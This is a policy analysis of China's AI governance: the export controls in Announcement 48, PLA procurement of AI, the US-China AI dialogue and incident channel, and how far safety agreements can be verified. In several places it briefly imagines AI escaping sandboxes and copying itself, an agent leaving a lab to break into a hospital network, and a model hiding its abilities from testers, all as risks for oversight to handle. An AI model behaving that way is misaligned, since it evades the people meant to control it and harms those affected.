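| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and the wider AI ecosystem | 27% |

Countries have found it easier to set up committees than to test models. Of the 24 countries, fewer than 40 per cent had stable arrangements for red teaming and safety audits. Only five had them for controlling deployment, and only six for reporting incidents and near misses.

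The written analysis contains no separate conclusion about China's readiness. It mentions China's rules on generative AI, labelling, human-like interaction and agents, and groups China with seven other upper-middle-income countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Vietnam). As a group, the eight had made progress on institutions and monitoring but were weaker on accountability and international coordination. That finding can't be taken as a result for China, which is the only one of the eight with several developers near the frontier.

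Even a good grade would be weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. The researchers count "deployment approval, licensing or filing" as evidence of control over deployment, so China's filing system counts in its favor on that indicator regardless of what the required tests leave out. But for risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend stricter measures: dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment, thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

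## Why does Beijing want to license exports of its strongest models?

Beijing wants to know which advanced AI technology is leaving China, and to be able to stop it. Officials say they are mainly worried about misuse. That concern fits the proposed bans on technologies such as AI that writes and disguises malicious code. It fits the frontier-model rules less well, because developers could still publish a model's weights worldwide under an automatic licence. Those rules seem aimed more at protecting Chinese know-how and gaining some bargaining power. They were still a draft when public comments closed on 15 November 2026, but companies already had to register exports.

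### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and science issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to ITHome's copy of the announcement, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. CSET (2025), which translated the previous edition of the catalogue, explains that nobody may export a banned technology, while a restricted one can be exported after a review. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six AI technologies on the proposed banned list and 17 on the restricted list.

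Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the proposed AI bans, which cover:

- AI that generates malicious code, alters it to escape detection and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
- large models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category;
- high-performance agents for those same sensitive settings;
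- systems that check whether media in cross-border data is fake, if their accuracy and recall (the share of fakes they catch) both reach 95 per cent.

The restricted list includes frontier models, the most capable agents, AI that finds software flaws, AI chip designs, and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. It also includes translation systems for languages spoken in China, which surprised ChinaTalk's analysts.

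The registration duty began on the day of the announcement. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or transfers control of the technology's owner to a foreigner. The commerce ministry can add other cases. The duty also applies to transfers already under way. Each company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at companies that publish code or share it with a foreign subsidiary.

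### Three tests for a frontier model

Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at the "global leading level", which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten.

Press accounts disagree about which models the controls would cover. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) describes either size or leading capability as enough. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes controls on models trained on "important data" that also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. If that were right, a developer could avoid the controls on a model of any size by not training it on important data.

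The annex to the announcement confirms the first reading. ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both worked from the annex and treat the three tests as alternatives. The annex has a separate entry for important data, which means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model trained on such data would need a licence even if it were small and mediocre.

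The important-data entry has two exceptions. The first applies if the data is already lawfully public. The second applies if the data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer shows that the data did not materially improve research capability in a core technology, that the developer took the necessary security measures, and that the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be 20 billion tokens, which is still a lot of sensitive text. Neither exception helps a developer whose model has 2 trillion parameters, because the size test applies separately.

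"Core technology" includes finished weights, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for speeding up training or inference (running a finished model). A company could therefore need a licence to send its training code abroad even if the model never left China.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. ChinaTalk reports that the ranking can come from "mainstream" testing organisations or large industrial platforms, and can cover overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. No ranking body is named. A cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone. A model ranked ninth in the world for safety could also qualify, although a high safety ranking is an odd reason to restrict exports. Rankings also change as competitors release models, so a developer could finish training a model without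 knowing whether it will need a licence.

Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that lets models run faster and more cheaply. Colville points out that DeepInfer supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then the most used model on the American platform OpenRouter. If OpenRouter counts as a ranking body, DeepInfer could be controlled technology for "inference acceleration" even though it isn't a model.

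### Why the size test catches more Chinese models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it easily meets the size test. It probably doesn't meet the compute test, because the largest Chinese training runs used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

| Model | 10²⁶ FLOP? | 2 trillion parameters? | Top ten? | Would it meet the draft's tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No, on current estimates | Yes | Makes no difference | Yes |
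| Imaginary model: 2×10²⁵ FLOP, 1 trillion parameters | No | No | No | No |
| The same model after it becomes the world's eighth most used | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The two tests give such different results because of the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of a model for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. The size test counts all the parameters, including the inactive ones.

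The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. By the rule of thumb, training it would reach 2×10²⁵ FLOP after about 35 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 175 trillion. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, training would pass 10²⁶ after 7 trillion tokens. A company that builds a model with so few active parameters will therefore meet the size test long before the compute test.

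In October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models that met the size test and none that met the compute test. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Zhipu all had models near or above 1 trillion parameters, so their next releases could meet the size test too. Staying just below the size limit might not help these companies, because a model good enough to be worth controlling would probably appear in a top-ten ranking anyway.

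The compute figure probably came from the United States, since it matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order and in the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which Washington withdrew that May. The research institute CCID translated the Diffusion rule into Chinese, hoping it would be useful to Chinese government departments, and a commerce ministry website carries the translation. The American rule controlled the weights of certain closed models, so Chinese officials had to decide what to do about open ones.

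### Selling, renting or publishing a model

Beijing decided that the rules for exporting a model should depend on how it leaves the country. The commerce ministry described the main cases for a restricted model in its answers to reporters (2026).

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| They use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | Outside the controls |
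| They run a lightweight version on their own device | Outside the controls |
| The developer runs it in its own cloud abroad | Counts as an export, but can get an automatic licence |
| The developer gives the weights to a foreign customer | Needs a licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

Kimi K3's published weights would still need no licence, because public technology is exempt. Moonshot would need a licence to export the parts it has kept private, such as the training code, and an automatic licence to publish a successor of the same size.

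The ministry says automatic licences would basically let companies "report and export at once" (即报即出). Nobody knows how quickly China would issue them, because it has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. It has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and Colville notes that those licences usually take ten working days.

This arrangement is hard to justify as protection against misuse. Moonshot needs an ordinary licence to give an unpublished model to one foreign bank, even though it knows the customer and can write limits into the contract, but the licence is automatic if it gives the same model to everyone on the internet.

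The timing matters because nobody can recall published weights. If Beijing cancelled a licence a week after release, Moonshot could delete only its own copy. A licence for open weights can therefore prevent harm only before the upload, and issuing it immediately leaves no time to examine the model. Ten working days would allow some testing if the developer had already shared earlier results. But the three frontier tests measure effort, size and rank, which indicate very little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

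The draft doesn't require developers to keep the weights of their strongest models closed or to release every model in stages, as Zhipu chose to do with GLM-5.3, but it gives Beijing the means to impose either requirement later. Requiring closed weights would put at risk the users and trust that open weights have won Chinese companies abroad. ChinaTalk calls openness their "secret sauce". Colville expects officials to use the system mostly for monitoring at first, but warns that they could one day delay, block or redirect open releases. He also thinks open-source researchers would lose out, because they are used to checking each other's work without government permission.

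The exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish before the final catalogue takes effect. A company that wanted certainty could release its next large model early, perhaps before it had finished testing for dangerous capabilities, which would undermine the rule's aim of preventing misuse.

### Preventing misuse

The ministry's stated reason is that terrorists or other "non-state actors" could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. It wants to prevent misuse and ensure that AI "remains under human control", as Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* puts it.

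The banned list gives some support to the view that safety is part of the motive. Colville's summary of the hacking entries includes AI that escapes sandboxes and copies itself, two of the abilities that safety researchers worry about most. The biomedical part of the announcement would ban exports of certain techniques for modifying pathogens, including "gain-of-function" methods, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. According to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), the exceptions for other biotechnology don't apply to these techniques. Officials who cared only about commercial advantage would have had little reason to write these entries.

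Other entries fit the explanation badly. A good detector of faked videos would help foreign governments and newspapers protect themselves, yet the draft would ban exports of some detectors and restrict others. The best argument for these limits is that an attacker with a copy of the detector could practise until the fakes got through. That is a fair point, but it concerns protecting China's own defences. An export rule also wouldn't stop a Chinese criminal from misusing a Chinese model at home.

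### Protecting Chinese technology

In ChinaTalk's view, the main purpose of controlling exports of frontier models, chips and clusters is to protect intellectual property. Even when a company publishes its weights, it usually keeps its training data and code private, and a competitor would need those to build the next model. The draft's list of core technologies closely matches this concern. Xi doesn't treat protecting intellectual property as separate from national security. He told a study session in 2020 that it "weighs on national security", in ChinaTalk's translation. Analysts in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, from the state-run Global Times, similarly talked about preventing the outflow of core technologies.

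The Manus case probably influenced the rules. To undo Meta's purchase of the start-up, regulators had to use a foreign investment review, and they acted about four months after the signing, when Meta could already have learned a good deal. Refusing a licence before a deal is easier than undoing a transfer of knowledge afterwards. Under Announcement 48, a company must register before control of listed technology passes to a foreigner. Under the final catalogue, ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence, and moving a company to Singapore, as Manus did, would no longer put its technology out of regulators' reach.

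The ministry had been preparing these controls for months. On 22 July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the ministry was consulting major AI and semiconductor companies about how to retain strategically important technology. Alibaba had a lot at stake because it sells access to its models abroad and plans to build much larger ones. The ministry later said it had fully considered leading companies' views. The exemption for APIs and the automatic licences for company-owned data centres abroad are what a firm like Alibaba would have asked for, which suggests that the companies had some influence.

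### Bargaining power

Beijing has also used the catalogue as a trade weapon. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's owner sold its American business. More recent additions concern battery materials and rare earths, for which foreign manufacturers depend heavily on China. Under separate controls introduced in April 2025, the commerce ministry caused severe shortages of rare earths abroad, mostly by processing licences slowly. A system that begins with automatic licences could work the same way if officials stopped issuing them promptly.

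A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 (2026) openly welcomes this. The writer argues that China, which used to fear that others would cut off its supplies, now has leverage of its own for the first time. Washington had recently shown what such leverage might look like when it asked Anthropic in June to bar foreigners from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, a restriction it later lifted.

The commerce ministry denies targeting any country and calls the revision routine. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times it was "more than routine maintenance". He is probably right, given the 40 additions and the new registration duty. But models would give China much less leverage than rare earths do. A carmaker that can't get magnets has to stop production, while a company refused a Chinese model can pay more for an American one or keep using Chinese weights it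 has already downloaded.

China has more to offer countries that need cheap AI. The ministry promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose opening Xi marked in July. That gives undecided governments a practical reason to join. For now, offering friendly countries easier access looks like more useful bargaining power than threatening to cut off the United States.

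### Since the comments closed

It is unclear what the ministries have done with the draft since 15 November. Akin's article of 20 November and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, both call it a proposal. But both firms seem to have written before the comment period ended, so the articles are weak evidence that the draft was still a proposal on those dates.

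In December 2022, the commerce ministry invited public comments on the last full revision of the catalogue, with a deadline of 28 January 2023. The ministries issued the final version on 21 December 2023, almost eleven months after that deadline. The law firm Han Kun (2024) found that they had cut further entries and, after hearing from industry, narrowed some of the new ones on frontier technology. The number of additions fell from seven to four. If companies get a similar hearing this time, the top-ten test is the obvious thing to narrow. Officials may be less accommodating, though, because the 2023 revision was meant to make technology trade easier and shrank the catalogue from 164 entries to 134.

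At the same pace, the new catalogue would arrive around October 2027. The registration requirement lasts until then, so the commerce ministry could have a year of records on who sends what abroad before it decides its first licence application under the new rules.

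## Does oversight reach military AI, and can China make safety agreements with rivals?

China's main AI rules don't cover the armed forces, which buy AI from some of the same companies and universities that serve civilian customers. China has agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 it also agreed with the United States to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. These agreements don't limit what either country may build, and neither side has a way to check what the other is doing.

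### Military-civil fusion and "intelligentised" warfare

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's policy of joining its defence and civilian industries so that the armed forces can use civilian technology. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace the policy to 2007, under Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao. Deng Xiaoping had started an earlier version in 1978, mainly to get state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Xi also wants private firms and universities to compete for defence contracts. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues think the goals are the same.

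The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI for what it calls "intelligentised" (智能化) warfare. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes this as the third stage of modernisation, after machinery and then networks and data. PLA doctrine is to paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command systems. AI is meant to help find weak points in these systems and speed up decisions. The PLA also hopes that software that advises commanders will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers.

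Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 public PLA requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. One unit wanted to predict world events from sources such as news reports. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others asked for ways to detect American ships and submarines, or to generate deepfakes. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA is trying out, but they don't show which systems it uses.

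### Who supplies the AI

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified 1,560 winners and looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two.

| Type of supplier | Known value of contracts | Average contract | Most contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | China Electronics Technology Group, 90 |
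| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | iFlytek Digital, 20 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 |

State arms makers still get most of the money, but companies that report no state ownership won the most contracts, 764. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system.

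Seven universities with close military ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, won 114 contracts. MIIT oversees all seven, which adds military research to its other duties. Among ordinary universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts and Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had rated a low risk for military ties, won five.

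The sample leaves out classified contracts and is missing a set of notices from early 2023. The contracts with a published price total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in the first year to 1,249 in the second, an increase of about 20 per cent, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16. They can't tell whether the fusion policy brought in the newer suppliers or whether China had more technology companies by then.

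In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that referred to DeepSeek's models and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen, according to its report in The Jerusalem Post. Neither company answered Reuters' questions. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, extract information and answer questions. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some military pilot projects are already under way.

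These tenders don't show that DeepSeek works for the army. Anyone can download its models, so a defence contractor could build the system without telling DeepSeek. For the same reason, a promise by DeepSeek to refuse military work would achieve very little.

### Which rules apply to the armed forces

Article 2 of the Interim Measures, the rules that require filing, exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A PLA unit that runs a DeepSeek model on its own network therefore does not have to file.

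Two broader laws leave military matters to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi. The commission makes separate rules for protecting military networks under the Cybersecurity Law and military data under Article 54 of the Data Security Law. So a company could put its public chatbot through the full civilian process and then adapt the same model for a drone unit without the cyberspace regulator seeing the adapted version.

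The commission may have strict rules of its own, but outsiders haven't seen any, so they can't assess them. Separating military AI from civilian oversight is also fairly normal. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, and few governments would let a civilian internet regulator inspect their weapons.

Some military oversight is visible in procurement. In February 2026 the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT firm with 266 employees, from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes such violations as fairly common. A supplier that lies in its bid may also lie about how well its product works, so the ban has some value for safety.

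The PLA also pays for testing tools. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for software to analyse uncertainty in systems that learn by trial and error, and for an environment to verify them. An army has good reason to want AI that works and obeys orders. But it also wants to act faster than its enemy, and a commander who has ten seconds to approve a target can't check much.

### Human control of weapons

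China has for years supported human control of weapons in fairly general terms. In July 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the world should prevent "autonomous machine killing" and make sure people could press a stop button.

An earlier Chinese paper, submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, was narrower. It listed five basic features of such weapons, including a complete absence of human control during a task and no way to stop them once started. A ban based on that definition would not cover most of the autonomous weapons an army might want. For example, it would allow a swarm of armed drones that picked its own targets, as long as a commander could call the drones back.

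In the most specific commitment, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a real step, because China had long been reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces with Washington. But the commitment is political and doesn't provide for inspections. It also covers only the final decision, so a leader could order a nuclear response without violating it even if an AI system had mistaken a satellite launch for a missile attack.

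The two countries had an obvious chance to renew the pledge on 19 November 2026, when Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) describes a four-point declaration covering nuclear risk, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and immunity for state officials. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, thinks the whole agreement would fit on an index card. The leaders repeated the 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but none of the reported points renews the commitment on AI.

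The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could cover AI in warning and command systems, but they set no date for it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September the two governments said they would establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November and open a channel for AI-related incidents, according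 to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the talks a dialogue on "SI", for superintelligence, while Xinhua's report refers only to artificial intelligence. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the two sides were still setting up the incident channel.

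The channel could be useful even if the governments distrust each other. Suppose an AI agent in a Chinese laboratory escaped its test environment and broke into an American hospital's network. Washington would have to decide quickly whether the break-in was a Chinese attack. An early message from Beijing, with technical details that American engineers could check, might prevent retaliation.

Beijing can send that message only if it knows about the escape, and China's incident rules may not require a developer to report an escape by an unreleased model. The international channel therefore depends partly on better reporting inside China. Washington would have a similar problem if an American company hid an incident or took a week to notice it.

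The history of military hotlines between China and the United States is not encouraging. Beijing suspended one in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore contact in November 2023 but rarely used the channel afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. On 2 and 3 November 2026, their defence officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreements.

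Holding the AI dialogue under the trade negotiations creates another weakness, because a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the talks just when the two sides need them. The arrangement also helps, since trade officials meet regularly and have their leaders' attention.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. Experts cited in WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) say the rules closed a large loophole that let Chinese companies use billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules.

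*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi kept promoting cooperation on AI as Trump arrived for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. When they met on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed guardrails were good. The same day, he told the other APEC leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI.

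The two statements are compatible if Trump wants to agree on guardrails directly with Xi, without an international regulator. But neither leader explained what a guardrail would be, and the public accounts of their meeting describe no new commitment on AI. It is also unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place. Xi and Trump expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could test the improved relations.

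### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also been building its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi announced when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. ul Khaliq (2026) describes it as having 29 member countries and a headquarters in Shanghai. An Associated Press report in The Yeshiva World says 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement with China, which could mean 30 members counting China.

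Xi's offers that day were mostly practical. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and gave 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings. Both are useful to a government with few AI experts and frequent floods. They also help Chinese technology spread, and China's draft export rules would make trade between members easier.

George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, sees the Shanghai organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains and includes Japan, Britain and India. If he is right, each power now has its own group of partners, and neither group includes both leading AI countries. The Shanghai organisation could help its members write rules for using AI, but it can't settle how far China and the United States should go in developing it.

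### The race argument

People who fear an AI race usually argue that each country speeds up because it expects the other to. A government may believe a slower pace would be safer for everyone and still refuse to slow down alone, because it could end up facing a rival with much better weapons.

A simple game makes the problem clearer. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for one country.

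| | The rival holds back | The rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **The country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **The country speeds up** | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* on average. Speeding up is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. In this version both countries prefer a slower pace, and the problem is a lack of trust. Inspections or a record of kept promises could solve it by raising *p*.

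Now suppose getting ahead alone is worth 4 instead of 2. Speeding up is then worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than 3*p*. Even a country that fully trusted its rival would break the agreement. Inspections would help only if the rival could respond in a way that made cheating unprofitable.

Much of the disagreement about China is over which version its leaders think they are in. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025 suggests the first, since he warned that "reckless competition" between countries would cause a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) suggests something closer to the second. It describes a China that hopes military AI will give the PLA an overwhelming edge. Leaders may also disagree with each other, and one leader may want restraint on self-improving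 AI but not on drones.

The race is easier to see in military AI than in chatbots. Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington respond to the PLA's quick experiments by reforming its own procurement and supporting rapid experimentation. That may be sensible advice for the United States, but it would also give Chinese planners who read it a good reason to request more funding.

The argument is weaker for general AI. It assumes that both countries have the same goal, but Beijing's clearest targets are for using AI in the economy. A country can also slow one dangerous line of work without falling behind in everything else. For example, neither government would lose much if it stopped its laboratories from building models that copy themselves to other computers.

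### How much are China's signals worth?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, thinks China may be open to an agreement. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) supports this view with statements dating back to 2023, including Xi's July speech on keeping AI under human control, the agreement with Biden, Ding's warning, and Premier Li Qiang's call for a global framework "as soon as possible". China also signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which countries including the United States agreed that many AI risks need international cooperation.

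The list is good evidence that China would discuss the subject. Chinese leaders have raised it repeatedly, to both domestic and foreign audiences, and have now started talks. An American president who proposed an agreement would not first have to persuade Beijing that AI could escape human control.

The list is weaker evidence of what China would accept. Of the twelve entries, seven concern the government and five concern scholars or the safety association CnAISDA. One researcher, Zeng Yi, appears in four of them. MIRI looked for promising statements, so the list leaves out less promising ones, such as the security minister's article of September 2026, which put political security first. Nearly all the entries also required no sacrifice from China, and none records it giving up a weapon, a model or a commercial advantage.

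Sceptics can offer other motives for China's talk of cooperation. A slowdown by the leading American companies would help Chinese developers catch up. Such talk also supports China's complaints about chip controls and appeals to countries that dislike American dominance. But an agreement that froze both countries at their present level would leave China in second place, so if Beijing accepted one, that would be a fairly convincing sign that its leaders were worried.

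Motive matters less when the other side can check a promise. Some promises are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | What outsiders could check | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set amount of compute | Large data centres, their power use and their chips | Runs split between sites, and efficient models below the limit |
| Tests before every release | Published results, and repeat tests on downloaded weights | Models that a laboratory never releases |
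| Warnings about serious incidents | Whether a warning arrived after an incident became known | Incidents that nobody outside discovers |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Very little without access to command systems | Almost everything, including AI that shapes the leader's information |

A compute limit looks like the easiest to verify, but China and the United States would struggle to agree on the number. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, would have little effect on Chinese developers at first, while several American companies would have to change their plans. A limit low enough to restrain both countries would require inspectors to watch many more data centres. It also wouldn't restrict military uses of existing models.

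Testing open-weight models is a more promising first step. Chinese and foreign researchers could run the same tests on the same weights and compare results without visiting a secret site. Probasco and colleagues think binding commitments on military decision software are unlikely, but that talks could produce minimum technical standards. For instance, both armies could require such software to show commanders how uncertain its outputs are.

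### Promises from a centralised state

If Xi promised that no Chinese developer would train a model above a certain capability level without outside testing, he would have some advantages in keeping that promise. Civilian regulators can't give orders to the PLA, but Xi leads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, so he can bind both civilians and the military. Officials who can tell state-funded data centres which chips to use could also tell them which training runs to refuse. If the national computing network is finished, officials should also have much better records of who is using how much compute.

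Central direction probably makes it easier to carry out a visible order, such as closing a large training cluster, but it would help much less with a rule that depends on honest reports from hundreds of laboratories. The Strategist notes that the party-state has been hard to steer in one direction and that officials enforce regulations unevenly. Provinces want successful AI companies, and private companies have their own data centres. A local official who reported a violation might lose a valuable project and embarrass the superiors who approved it.

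Foreigners would find it harder to check whether China had kept a safety agreement, because the people who made the promise would also control most of the evidence. A Chinese developer that found a violation could report it to a ministry, which could keep it secret. Journalists, courts and opposition politicians in the United States have more freedom to expose a broken commitment, although they can't see most military programmes either.

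Researchers can quickly lose access to public evidence about military AI. Probasco and colleagues believe the PLA published unusually explicit procurement requests to attract companies that had not worked with it before. Competition between suppliers therefore gave researchers a rare look at military AI. The requests are no longer online, so other researchers can't check the originals.

The Americans worry that they couldn't tell whether China was keeping a deal, while Chinese negotiators may reasonably worry that it would not survive the next US election. Biden left office two months after his agreement with Xi, and his successor can abandon a political commitment without a vote in Congress.

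Small commitments would let both sides learn more before they rely on a large one. Each side could send a test message through the incident channel every month, at an unannounced time, and record how long the other takes to answer. They could also agree in writing to keep the channel open during a crisis over Taiwan, because Beijing suspended the hotline in 2022.

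## Does state mobilisation help or hinder safety oversight?

State mobilisation makes it easier for China's leaders to stop a dangerous AI project, but harder for them to find out in time that it is dangerous. They showed their power over companies between 2020 and 2022, when regulators cracked down on the country's largest internet firms. The difficulty of detecting danger is clearer in an older case, in which one ministry built, ran and supervised a prestige railway programme and serious design flaws went uncorrected until 40 people had died. Much of the pressure to hurry comes from competition, however, which American laboratories also face.

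### The case that it helps

China already has systems that AI safety oversight could build on. Companies must file public chatbots before launch, and since the early 2000s an emergency system called "One Plan, Three Systems" has set out who is responsible in a crisis and helped the state move resources quickly. Officials have used it for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. Zhang and colleagues think regulators could extend both the filing requirement and the emergency system to catastrophic AI risks.

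But as they acknowledge, filing mostly concerns content and security. An emergency system also depends on someone noticing the emergency. A flood is easy to see, but a model that hides its abilities from testers gives no such visible warning.

The state also has leverage over companies through capital, contracts and data. Johnson describes this leverage as a problem for American export controls, but it could also serve safety. An official worried about a model could delay a state investment, or ask a state-funded data centre to refuse a training run, without waiting for a new law.

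Officials have already become closely involved with DeepSeek. By July 2025, according to Singer and Sheehan, authorities in Zhejiang province were reportedly screening investors before they met the company's leaders and had told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees had reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. DeepSeek had not yet taken state investment, so officials evidently don't need shares in a laboratory to influence it.

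However, all these measures protected Chinese technology. Singer and Sheehan don't report that anyone from the province asked what the models could do. China's leading AI researchers were also told to avoid travelling to the United States. That may have made safety slightly worse, since researchers often hear about new dangers from foreign colleagues.

### The case that it hinders

The offices that promote AI also help regulate it, most obviously the industry ministry (MIIT) and the planning commission (NDRC). Singer and Sheehan trace the NDRC's growing influence to the 2023 rules on generative AI. The NDRC signed them second, after the cyberspace regulator (CAC) and ahead of five other bodies, and signature order is one measure of power in the Chinese bureaucracy. Singer and Sheehan also describe an effort to make officials assess how new regulations would affect the economy, especially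 business confidence, but they mention no matching requirement to assess growth programmes for AI risks.

The best defence of this arrangement is that a regulator cut off from industry may not understand what it regulates. MIIT has engineers and a research academy that has tested models for dangerous capabilities. The CAC, which decides on filings, isn't mainly a promoter, and Singer and Sheehan say it learned what information was useful by dealing directly with companies. The overlap does most harm when a ministry has to choose between keeping a launch date and acting on an unwelcome test result, because it can make that choice without outsiders knowing.

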